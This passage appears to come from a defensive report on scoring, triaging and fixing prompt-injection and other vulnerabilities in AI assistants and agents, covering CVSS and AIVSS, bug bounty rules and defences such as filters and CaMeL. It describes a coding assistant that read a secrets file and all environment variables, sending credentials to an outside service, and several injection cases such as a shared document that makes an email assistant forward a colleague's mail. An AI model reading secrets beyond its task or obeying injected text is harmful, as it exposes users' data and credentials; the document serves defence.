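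CVSS 4.0 splits the attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers the protections an attacker has to defeat, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target, including the need to win a race between two operations. The split helps an analyst explain a choice, but neither metric neatly covers a model's tendency to give different answers to the same text.

### Scoring a whole attack path

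Another complaint about CVSS is that it gives too many AI attacks similar scores. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS 3.1 metrics vary too little across individual attacks on language models. Many of these attacks arrive over a network, need no account and expose data, so most of their metric values are the same.

Nagaraja and Bahsi propose scoring the path an attacker follows instead of each flaw by itself. They apply the method to a model of a healthcare assistant that can read patients' records. The analyst starts with a harm, such as a leak of those records, and works backwards through everything the attacker would need:

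1. The preconditions come first. To inject a prompt, for instance, the attacker might be a malicious user or might intercept a real user's traffic.
2. The attack itself follows, in this case the injection.
3. The analyst gives each of these steps a CVSS exploitability score and combines them, according to whether the attacker needs all the steps or can choose between them.
4. The harm at the end of the path determines the impact, so the analyst counts it once.

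The analyst can then add a control, such as stronger authentication, and recalculate the path. In the healthcare example, many attacks passed through a few shared points, so one control at such a point could obstruct several attacks.

The method fits attacks like EchoLeak, which depended on weaknesses in retrieval, output filtering and a Teams service. It would help a company compare the value of fixing each one. Its numbers are less reliable than they look because the researchers had to make assumptions about AI attacks that had no comparable CVE. The method is better suited to planning defences than to scoring a single report.

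### AIVSS and the risk of agents

OWASP has tried to extend CVSS with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. AIVSS supporters argue that a flaw may be more dangerous in an agent, which can choose tools, remember instructions and act without supervision. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to Spektion, a security vendor, this version combines a CVSS 4.0 base score, an agent-risk score, a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations.

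Aviv and colleagues' study of the payments protocol gives a full worked example with version 0.5, an earlier draft that OWASP published for comment. The agent-risk score in that version is the sum of ten factors:

- autonomy of action
- use of tools
- use of memory
- changing identity
- interaction with other agents
- unpredictable behaviour
- ability to modify itself
- planning towards a goal
- awareness of context
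- opacity, or how hard its workings are to inspect

Each factor is 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present, so the total runs from 0 to 10. The formula averages that total with the CVSS score and multiplies the result by the other two factors:

AIVSS = (CVSS + agent risk) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

Aviv and colleagues set threat maturity to 0.97, the value for attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has seen in production. They set mitigation to 1, meaning no control reduces the risk.

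One of their attacks replays a mandate, which is a signed record of what the user agreed to buy. An attacker who gets an agent to reuse a valid mandate could obtain a payment the user never approved. The attack has a CVSS score of 8.9 and an agent-risk score of 4.0, so its AIVSS score is (8.9 + 4.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or 6.3 after rounding. This lowers its severity rating from High to Medium.

| Attack | CVSS 4.0 | Agent risk | AIVSS 0.5 |
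|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a mandate by one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Replay of a mandate by several agents at once | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Outside text that influences a purchase before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

#### Should agent risk lower a score?

The drop from 8.9 to 6.3 is hard to justify if readers treat AIVSS as a corrected CVSS score. The user loses the same amount of money whether an agent or an ordinary program replays the mandate, and the agent's partial autonomy and memory can only make the flaw more severe.

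The drop comes from the averaging. With a multiplier of 0.97, the result exceeds the CVSS score only if the agent-risk score is at least 6% higher than the CVSS score. The replay attack would need an agent-risk score of 9.5 out of 10 to stay at 8.9. A conventional flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 and no agent factors would fall to 4.3, even if it gave an attacker control of every customer's chatbot.

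AIVSS makes more sense as a way to rank threats to agents. Higher agent risk always raises the score, as the replay by several agents shows. The formula also ranked the attack through outside text above the replay, even though the replay had a higher CVSS score, and a company planning its defences might want that order. Aviv and colleagues chose the average because it keeps scores between 0 and 10 and gives both parts equal weight.

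AIVSS scores are easy to mistake for CVSS scores. They have the same range, and Aviv and colleagues use the same names for the severity bands, so a manager who sees "6.3, Medium" has no reason to suspect that the underlying flaw is High. There is also little evidence to support the equal weighting.

Averaging also has a mathematical problem. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool that uses the ten factors, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels rather than measurements, because the step from 2 to 5 may not represent the same increase in severity as the step from 4 to 7. It therefore sorts flaws into groups without doing arithmetic on their scores. If the scores are only ranked labels, the average of 8.9 and 4.0 has no clear meaning.

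A team can avoid these problems by leaving the CVSS score unchanged and reporting the agent factors beside it. When two flaws have similar scores, the factors can help the team decide which to repair first. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should give the version and the two scores used to calculate it, since later versions may combine them differently.

### Letting a model assign the score

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, also keep agent risk separate from CVSS. They score agents' skills, and argue that a combined number would hide cases in which the two scores disagree. Their own measure, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), rates a skill from 0 to 3 on five points:

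- how easily outside text can redirect it
- how sensitive its data is
- whether its actions are reversible
- how many people or systems it could affect
- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills

A weighted sum gives a score from 0 to 10. Hossain and colleagues imagine a skill that deletes emails matching a user's request. It scores 7.2, partly because deletion is permanent and the user's text goes straight into the skill's instructions.

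A language model reads each skill and assigns all the values. For CVSS 4.0, it chooses the metrics and ordinary software calculates the score. The researchers tested the method on 100 skills, 78 of them malicious and 22 harmless. The SARS column below applies their formula to the average ratings they report:

| Type of problem | Average CVSS 4.0 | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.6 |
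| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.1 |

Skills that expose data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, well inside the Low band. Hossain and colleagues say the average is this low because CVSS can't represent data theft caused by a skill's written instructions.

The explanation is doubtful, because EchoLeak also used written instructions to steal data, and Microsoft and the NVD both scored it 7.5 or higher. Under CVSS 4.0, a flaw that lets a stranger read highly sensitive data over a network without the victim's help scores 8.7. An average of 1.84 therefore probably means the model recorded little or no loss of confidentiality for many of the skills. Fewer than half of the 1,299 evaluations on the project's public leaderboard produced a CVSS score above zero.

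CVSS is also awkward for scoring malicious skills. It measures the severity of a flaw in a product, but a malicious skill is closer to malware, which does what its author intended. The analyst must decide whether the vulnerable product is the skill, the agent that loads it or the marketplace that distributes it, and each choice could give a different score.

#### How reliable is the judge?

The results depend heavily on which model does the judging. Hossain and colleagues tried four on the labelled skills:

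| Judge | Skills it marked as vulnerable | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 5.06 |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 5.57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% | 1.74 |

These are fairly old open-weight models, and newer ones may agree more closely. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges and recording which model produced each score. A single judge can also give different answers on different runs.

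The paper's headline result is that its judge caught all 78 malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. This needs caution, because the paper's results table gives a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms. The test also included only 22 harmless skills, so the researchers calculate that the judge could be right about as few as 85% of harmless skills in general.

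The method fixes two CVSS metrics in advance, so every skill is rated as attackable over a network and as having low attack complexity. Reviewers can't use these scores to study the dispute over attack complexity, because the judge never rates it.

The judge also reads a skill without running it. It gave the maximum score of 10.0 to windows-control, a skill that automates a Windows desktop, and marked it as already under attack, though reading a skill's files can't establish that. The marketplace's review rated the same skill only suspicious, with medium confidence, and noted that it had no more access than the logged-in user and sent no data over the network.

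The judge is a language model that reads text from strangers, so it is itself open to prompt injection. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a skill's author could include instructions aimed at the judge and so influence the skill's score.

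## How should a report be triaged?

A severity score doesn't tell a security team whether a report describes a real vulnerability or who has to repair it. For a report about an AI system, the team has seven decisions to make, normally in this order:

1. Reproduce the result and record how often it occurs.
2. Name the security boundary that the attack crosses.
3. Establish whether the attack needs the model.
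4. Identify whose authority the attack uses.
5. Assign an owner: the model provider, the application developer, the tool maker or the customer.
6. Set the severity.
7. Choose immediate containment.

This order saves work, because a report needs no severity score if the behavior it describes crosses no boundary. But a team that sees data leaving a live system should stop the leak before making the other decisions.

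### Reproducing a result that varies

Because prompt injections work only some of the time, a team shouldn't close a report after one failed test. To repeat the test fairly, the team needs a record of the reporter's conditions:

- the exact model version, since a vendor can update a hosted model without renaming the product
- the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary
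- the system instructions, the connected tools and their permissions
- the contents of the agent's memory at the start of each run
- the attacker's text and the user's request, word for word
- the number of runs, the number of successes and what counted as a success

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, asks reporters for the conversation ID they get by typing "/id" into the chat. Staff can use an ID like this to find the original exchange, which may prove that the attack worked once even if nobody can repeat it.

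If all of the team's attempts to reproduce the attack fail, the attack may still work some of the time. More failed attempts put a lower ceiling on its plausible success rate. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^20, which equals 5% when *p* is about 13.9%. So 20 failures are consistent with any true rate up to about 13.9%, using a one-sided 95% bound.

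| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The runs are independent only if nothing carries over between them, so the team should open a new session and restore the agent's memory to its starting state before each one. It should also keep the product's normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model tends to give the same answer every time, so the team may learn little more from 20 runs than from one. The bound applies only to the text the team tested, and an attacker can write other texts.

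A team can often confirm the flaw without a successful injection. In the salary-file attack, the model returned a harmful tool call and the harness carried it out. The model's output varies between runs, but the harness usually treats the same call the same way. An engineer can therefore submit the tool call from the reporter's log to the harness in a test account and see whether it goes through. If it does, one run is enough to confirm that the control is missing, and the team only has to estimate how often the model will produce such a call.

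Some companies set a minimum success rate. For reports of outside text hijacking a victim's agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A small test can easily misjudge whether an attack meets that threshold. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time on average has about a one in eight chance of succeeding fewer than ten times in 20 runs.

The threshold is defensible for deciding which reports to pay for, since unreliable ones take up a lot of staff time. But it is a poor way to decide what to fix, because an attacker can retry an attack that works 40% of the time.

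### Boundary, model and authority

The team can test whether an attack crosses a boundary by completing this sentence: "Someone with only [this access] can read or do [that], which belongs to [someone else]." A reporter who can't fill in the last part probably hasn't found a vulnerability. In a bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft asked reporters to explain how they expected the system to behave. This question is useful on any report form, because reporters often name the boundary when they answer it.

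An engineer can check whether the attack needs the model by trying it without one, for instance by sending the same request directly to the tool or the upload service. If the attack still works, the flaw is conventional and the company's ordinary process can handle it. If the attack needs the model's output, the engineer also records how often it succeeds.

Whose data leaked and whose authority the harness used are separate questions. The harness may have acted with the employee's login, a project's access token or a service account that works for every customer. The team should be able to tell which from the logs for the final action. If it was the service account, the team has to assume that other customers were at risk, even if only one victim appears in the report.

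### Finding the owner

The owner should be whoever can supply the missing control:

| What went wrong | Owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model update made the model much more likely to follow outside text | Model provider | A new version fails injection tests that the old one passed |
| The application let data out or acted without approval | Application developer | EchoLeak |
| A tool failed to enforce its own permission check | Tool maker | The consent check in Amazon Strands Agents Tools |
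| An agent had more access than its task required | Customer | The build scripts in PromptPwnd |

Microsoft's rules divide responsibility in some of the same ways. Its consumer programme directs reports about flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but Microsoft accepts reports of flaws in third-party components that are part of its service. Its programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design", leaving the customer responsible for them. That is fair when the customer ignored clear advice, but less so when the customer accepted the product's default settings.

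Some flaws have several owners, and each may think another should act. Piao and colleagues note that a reporter may not know which company's model an application uses. They recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or say publicly which AI services they depend on and where to report flaws in them. The application developer should also keep its own copy of the report open, because it may be able to block the leak within a day, while the provider may need months to retrain a model.

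### Containment

Once the team has an owner and a severity rating, it can temporarily block the attack while leaving the rest of the product working. Depending on the attack route, that could mean turning off external images, requiring approval for outgoing mail, removing one tool or revoking a token. Blocking the exact wording of the reported injection is the weakest choice, because an attacker can rephrase it.

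The team should save the evidence before removing anything. Deleting a malicious document or clearing an agent's memory may destroy the only copy of the attacker's instructions, which investigators will need to search for other victims.

### Four worked reports

The four reports below are invented. A team can close one of them quickly, and its AI specialists may not need to see another.

#### A revealed system prompt

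Suppose a customer sends a screenshot that appears to show a support chatbot's system prompt. The operator first compares it with the real prompt, because a model can make up plausible instructions. If the text is genuine, the operator then checks which security boundary the leak crossed. Usually it crossed none, because the instructions only describe the chatbot's job. In line with its severity table, Microsoft lists attempts to leak the system prompt among the issues that typically earn no Copilot bounty.

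Someone should still read the prompt before closing the report. If it contains a password, the operator needs to replace the password immediately. It might also contain a rule such as "never refund more than $100". If no other control enforces that limit, a customer could talk the chatbot into a larger refund. In that case, the team should open a new report about the refund tool, which ought to enforce the limit itself.

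#### A jailbreak in the reporter's own session

If a user persuades an assistant to write a convincing phishing email, the attack crosses no security boundary, because the user asked for the text and no one else's data or permissions are involved.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its programme at the time. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the impact hard to assess. They are also hard to tell apart, which is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw. Google (2023) had also excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

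The security team can close the report and pass it to whoever is responsible for the assistant's content. To help that team rank it, Barlow, a writer at the bug bounty platform Intigriti, recommends a severity table in *Beyond CVSS* (2026) based on the type of harm, the audience and the customer's worst case. For example, hateful language would do more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Intigriti sells help with such tables, but the recommendation is sound because the CVSS base score has no metric for offence or damage to a brand.

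A report can reveal a security flaw even if everything happened in the reporter's own session. Barlow also describes a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders. If an injection makes it return another customer's order, the attacker has seen someone else's data from within their own session. This is a security flaw, and CVSS can score it.

#### A shared document that sends out a colleague's mail

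A reporter sets up two test accounts at the same company. The first shares a document with the second, whose user asks an email assistant to summarise it. The assistant writes the summary and also forwards the second user's recent mail to an outside address. The reporter says the forwarding happened in three of ten runs.

The reporter's attack succeeded in three of ten runs, but the team tries it 20 times and never succeeds. If the success rate had been the same in both sets of runs, all three successes would have fallen among the reporter's ten only about 3% of the time. Something has probably changed, and the logs show that the vendor updated the model between the two tests.

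Closing the report as fixed would be a mistake, because the new model might still follow the document in up to 13.9% of runs, and a different document might work better. An engineer therefore submits the original tool call in a test account. The harness sends the mail without anyone's approval, which confirms that the control is missing. A programme that requires a working attack on the latest version might refuse to pay the reporter, but the company should still repair the flaw.

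The attack crosses the security boundary between one employee and a colleague's mailbox. It needs the model to work, and it uses the permissions of the colleague who asked for the summary. The application developer is responsible for the flaw, unless the customer built the agent and switched off an approval step. On Microsoft's scale, the severity is Critical or Important, depending on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction.

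The developer can contain the flaw by requiring approval before the assistant sends mail outside the company. Staff should then search the logs for messages the assistant sent to outsiders just after reading a shared document.

#### Path traversal in an agent's file upload

An agent lets users upload files for analysis. The application saves each file under the name the user gave it, without checking whether it leads outside the upload folder. A reporter shows that a specially chosen name can overwrite a file elsewhere on the server.

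The engineer sends the same upload without starting a conversation, and it works every time. The model isn't involved, so the report should go to the ordinary product security team. Queuing it for AI specialists may delay the repair for no benefit.

The triager still needs to check whether the attack crosses a security boundary. Some agents give each user a separate sandbox, and a user who can overwrite only files in their own sandbox may have gained nothing. Here the upload service runs under its own account on a shared server, so the attacker can damage files that belong to the operator and other users.

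The owner is the application developer, or the tool maker if the upload code comes from a library. In the CVSS score, the integrity metric should reflect the overwritten files. Confidentiality should be None unless the reporter or the team shows that the attacker can also read data. The developer can temporarily turn off uploads or restrict the service's account to the upload folder.

### A leak without an attacker

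Agents can also expose secrets during ordinary work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case observed by NordLayer, a security company whose AI Scout product monitors such activity. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing a GitLab access token.

The same file contained production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an external AI service. When the assistant later worked on a copy of the project without the file, it read all the environment variables on the computer, which exposed more passwords. Its output then included a warning that it had leaked secrets, along with advice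 to replace them.

No outsider wrote the text that led to the exposure, so the case isn't an AI workflow vulnerability as defined here. It belongs to the company's incident response process, which handles exposed passwords whatever the cause. The incident response team should replace the credentials, check whether anyone has used them and find out what the AI service stored. The project's engineers should then put the GitLab token where the assistant can read it without seeing the other secrets.

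The vulnerability team should get involved if an outsider could cause the same behaviour. For instance, an attacker might add a comment to the proposed changes that makes the assistant read the file and publish its contents. That attack would belong in a separate report because it involves a security boundary, a victim and an exfiltration channel.

TechRadar also reports that an employee wanted an assistant to read the company's internal documentation. The approved connection appeared to block access, so the employee asked whether a new API token would work, and it did. The staff who manage access rights should handle this case. They need to know whether the employee could already read those pages, and why the company allowed people to create tokens that bypass the approved connection.

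### What vendors agree to receive

Someone who finds a flaw may have nowhere to report it. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 8% of model providers lacked one, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. The researchers drew their sample from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. Smaller companies outside those lists may do worse.

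Only 18% of the 264 vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection, given earlier, is based on 14 policy mentions. Ten of those were acceptances, which would be about 4% of all the vendors, though others may accept such reports under general rules about data theft.

Among vendors that mentioned AI, 65% promised a response within a set period, compared with 31% of the others. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public reward rates for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

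#### Bounty rules at four companies

Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, and several companies have since changed their rules. Companies now differ more in how they sort reports than in which harms they care about.

Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in consumer Copilot that it rates Moderate or higher. It generally doesn't pay for injections that affect only the attacker. The listed maximum is $8,000 for the category that includes prompt injection, $12,000 for information disclosure, and $30,000 for code injection. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest award, so a reporter has good reason to describe what the injection made possible.

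One of Microsoft's exclusions lets it decline to pay for types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Reporters outside the company cannot easily know which types those are. Interpreted broadly, the exclusion could cover most prompt injections.

The bug bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak, ran only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, for participants in a hacking event. But according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, Microsoft has adopted an "In Scope By Default" policy that rewards some research its programmes didn't cover.

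Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme in 2025 (*VRP 2025 Year in Review*). Payments depend on the effect on the victim and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek lists a maximum of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data.

OpenAI's earlier policy excluded problems it couldn't fix directly, but the company has since opened a safety bounty that covers hijacked agents and stolen user data. SecurityWeek reports in *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* that the programme accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage the reports and may pass them to each other. This reduces the risk that a report gets lost because its sender chose the wrong form.

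Anthropic took the broadest approach to model behaviour in 2025. Piao and colleagues count it among nine vendors that actively encouraged AI reports. Its policy invited reports of safety concerns about its Claude models, and it had expanded its bounty to help improve its safeguards. Anthropic might therefore have been interested in a jailbreak that Google would have rejected, though as a safety problem rather than a data leak.

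### A dispute over one report

People who agree that a flaw is real can still disagree sharply about how much harm to count. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a Huntr report about software that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. The vendor and the reporter agreed on a CVSS score of 8.1 (High), but the National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 3.5 (Low).

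The higher score makes sense if the attacker can use the new address to reset the password and take over the account. Feng and colleagues say that the Huntr score counts such a takeover, although the report never claimed one. The lower score fits a narrower reading, in which the attacker has only been shown to change one setting.

A test could settle much of this disagreement. If a password reset sent to the new address gives the attacker the account, the takeover has been demonstrated and the score should include it. If the product asks for further proof of identity, the lower score is more reasonable. Reports about agents need the same check. If a reporter has extracted one email but writes that the attack "could expose the entire mailbox", the team should find out whether the assistant's tools can reach the rest.

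### Can a model do the triage?

Companies have a growing incentive to automate triage. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used software, paused new submissions because it had received too many AI-generated reports. Google now prefers short reports that contain a way to reproduce the bug and little else. For a prompt injection, the report should include the number of runs.

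In an October 2026 study, Feng and colleagues tested whether language models could set a report's severity. They gave eight models 240 vulnerability reports from Huntr, each with a CVSS rating that the vendor and reporter had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always choosing "Medium" would have scored 39.2%. Further training on similar reports raised the best result to 56.3%, but the researchers chose that setup using the same 240 reports, so the figure is probably too high.

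Most of the errors were overestimates of severity. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst scored 91% too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model scored more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low. For a security team, this is worse than random error, because minor flaws move up the queue and delay the repair of serious ones.

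Feng and colleagues examined four reports in detail and identified three mistakes:

- **Counting possible harm as actual harm.** One report described a path traversal flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that this could lead to control of the server. The agreed rating for confidentiality was None. Every model that gave a usable rating chose High.
- **Confusing serious damage with a change of scope.** In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The scope is unchanged because the same security authority controls Word and the files. All eight models said it had changed.
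- **Assuming the worst when information is missing.** Models often noted that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher score.

Assuming the worst case isn't always a mistake. The CVSS user guide tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case when they score flaws in software libraries, because they can't know how every application uses the library.

The eight models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old. The researchers tried a much newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. With access to the CVSS specification and a calculator, it made no arithmetic errors. But it too assumed an account takeover in the report about the email address, and scored the flaw 6.1. A more capable model may be better at imagining how an attack could continue, but that doesn't help if the report gives no evidence that the attack would continue.

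#### Separating evidence from claims

The researchers then rewrote the four reports in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the attacker's starting position, the ability the attacker gained, the effect the test showed, the consequences the reporter claimed, and the facts nobody had established. Claude Opus 5.5 lowered its score for the email report from 6.1 to 4.2 when given this version.

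This idea is promising but has little evidence behind it. A model filled in the fields, and an earlier version stating that the reporter had not claimed a takeover produced a score of 2.4. The wording of the fields can therefore influence the score, much as the original story did. Reporters who are paid more for severe flaws would also have a reason to exaggerate in whichever field affected the score most.

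Human scores are also an imperfect standard. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 68% of participants changed their own CVSS ratings when they reassessed the same flaws. The paper's test of six models on more than 31,000 CVE descriptions found that performance varied widely by metric. GPT-5 was right about user interaction 89% of the time, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. For attack complexity, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the most common answer. Analysts already disagree about attack complexity for prompt injections, so a model's rating of it deserves little weight.

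A cautious team could let a model suggest the CVSS values and have ordinary software calculate the score, which removes the arithmetic errors. Feng and colleagues recommend that a person review any High or Critical rating that depends on a chain of possible consequences, a change of scope or missing information. Someone should also check a sample of the reports rated Medium, because the models rarely recognised Low reports.

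The triage assistant also needs protection, because bug reports are untrusted content from strangers and often describe unfixed flaws. An assistant that reads them should not be able to close reports, approve payments or send messages outside the company. If it runs on another company's servers, the team is also sharing details of its unfixed flaws with that company. Feng and colleagues note that some vendors may therefore use only models they can run themselves.

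## What counts as a fix?

A company that claims to have fixed the salary-file attack could mean one of three things. It may have trained a classifier to recognise the supplier's email, which blocks one reported attack. It may have stopped the assistant from sending mail outside the company without approval, which removes a route to harm however the attacker words the email. Or it may have removed the underlying weakness, so that text in an email can no longer direct the assistant.

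Developers can often remove the underlying weakness when it lies in ordinary code. The patches in the LiLCVE tests did this without changing any model. Prompt injection is harder to fix because a model processes instructions and data as one sequence, which is why David C doubts that it will ever be completely fixed.

Injection is also hard to fix because some user requests require the assistant to act on outside text. An employee may ask it to pay the bill in a file, and the amount and payee are in the file. A model that ignored everything in outside text would resist injection but couldn't pay the bill. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 published defences, found that 34 can't handle tasks like this because they follow only the user's prompt.

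In practice, then, most defences either make attacks less likely to work or limit what a successful one can do.

### Training and input classifiers

A vendor can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions over text in documents, or add a classifier that scans each document first. In the email assistant, the classifier would scan the supplier's message and remove the suspicious part before the harness builds the prompt. Developers can add a classifier without redesigning the product.

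These defences often look better in tests than they are. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against a fixed attack from AgentDojo, and then let a language model rewrite the attack over six rounds. The rewriting model learned only how often each version succeeded. Three filters protecting an agent on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave these results:

| Filter | Success of the fixed attack | Success of adapted attacks |
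|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

A strong model can also make a weak defence look good. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any filter would have scored well on that model.

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the agents' completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agents needed. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, reports the same problem with both filters. An email assistant with such a filter might summarize a supplier's email without mentioning its legitimate request for a signed form.

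Vague requests are the hardest to protect. When a user named the action and all its details, adapted attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, they succeeded 54.2% of the time. An attacker can make an injection look like an ordinary item on such a list, which makes it hard for a filter to detect.

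A classifier is still worth having if it stops some attacks and its drawbacks are acceptable. But its failure rate depends on the attacker's skill, and David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Closing exfiltration channels

The email assistant's developer can block external images and limit whom the assistant can email. These controls work even if the model follows the injected instructions, because the application blocks the request that would carry the data out.

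Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide to designing agents, also suggests that an assistant that books travel should open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it has constructed itself. This would block the method used in EchoLeak, where the model wrote the secret into an address.

Blocking one channel leaves the others open, and an attacker who wants the assistant to delete files doesn't need a channel for sending data out. Some blocks also disrupt work more than others. Employees would hardly miss outside images in a summary, but a sales team that writes to new customers every day would notice a ban on unknown recipients.

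A more precise rule compares the recipients with the people who are already allowed to read the data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, the assistant may send text based on both only to Ben and Chloe. This rule would have kept the salary file from an outsider if the company's records of who may read it were correct. An injection could still make the assistant send a misleading message to people on the list.

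### Narrowing permissions

A valid login lets the assistant into a mailbox but, as OpenAI points out, doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised. The harness could stop the salary-file attack by withholding the file-search and sending tools while the assistant summarises unread mail.

A harness can limit an agent to what a task needs only if those needs can be identified in advance. A defence called Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it needs at the start of a task and removes the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 20 against one with Tool Filter. On AgentDyn's fully open-ended tasks, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agents completed no tasks because nobody could have listed the right tools at the start.

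Progent, a more flexible system, writes rules for each task and can update them as the task proceeds. In the AutoDojo tests, it lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points, and adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini.

Developers can also write the rules by hand. *LivePI* (2026) reports that adding seven custom rules to a standard set cut attack success to zero with little effect on 123 ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote the seven rules for risks in their test environments, such as access to cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings. The result shows how well handwritten rules can work when developers have identified the dangerous actions, but it is weaker evidence of how well they work when developers have overlooked some.

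### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. If the finance employee asked the assistant to summarise her latest emails and send the summary to her manager, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads her request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
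2. The harness runs the program and stores the emails where the planning model can't see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. The harness keeps a record that the summary came from untrusted content. Before sending it, the harness checks whether the company's policy allows that data to go to that recipient.

An instruction in the supplier's email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a search for the salary file, because the program was complete before either model processed the email.

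FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the planning model more freedom. The harness labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. The planning model may read an untrusted email, but the harness then blocks privileged actions that depend on the email's contents.

The planning model can also send the isolated model a narrow question, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions, so the company's policy can allow the assistant to act on it. The isolated model can then copy the date and participants into a calendar entry. That step still relies on the email for accurate details.

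#### What the separation costs

FIDES let none of the test attacks break a policy when its policy checks were on, but 21 succeeded when the checks were off, so hiding the emails from the planning model was not enough. The researchers used one fixed attack and didn't count injections that only altered text or did something the policy allowed, so attackers may still have had some influence even with the checks on. But rewording an attack should help much less against FIDES than against a classifier, because it doesn't change where the text came from.

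The checks made agents less useful. These are the shares of ordinary tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss comes from the model's mistakes. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

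#### Where the guarantee ends

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent passes text to another. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a prompt injection, which the coordinating agent passed along with the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email to the attacker.

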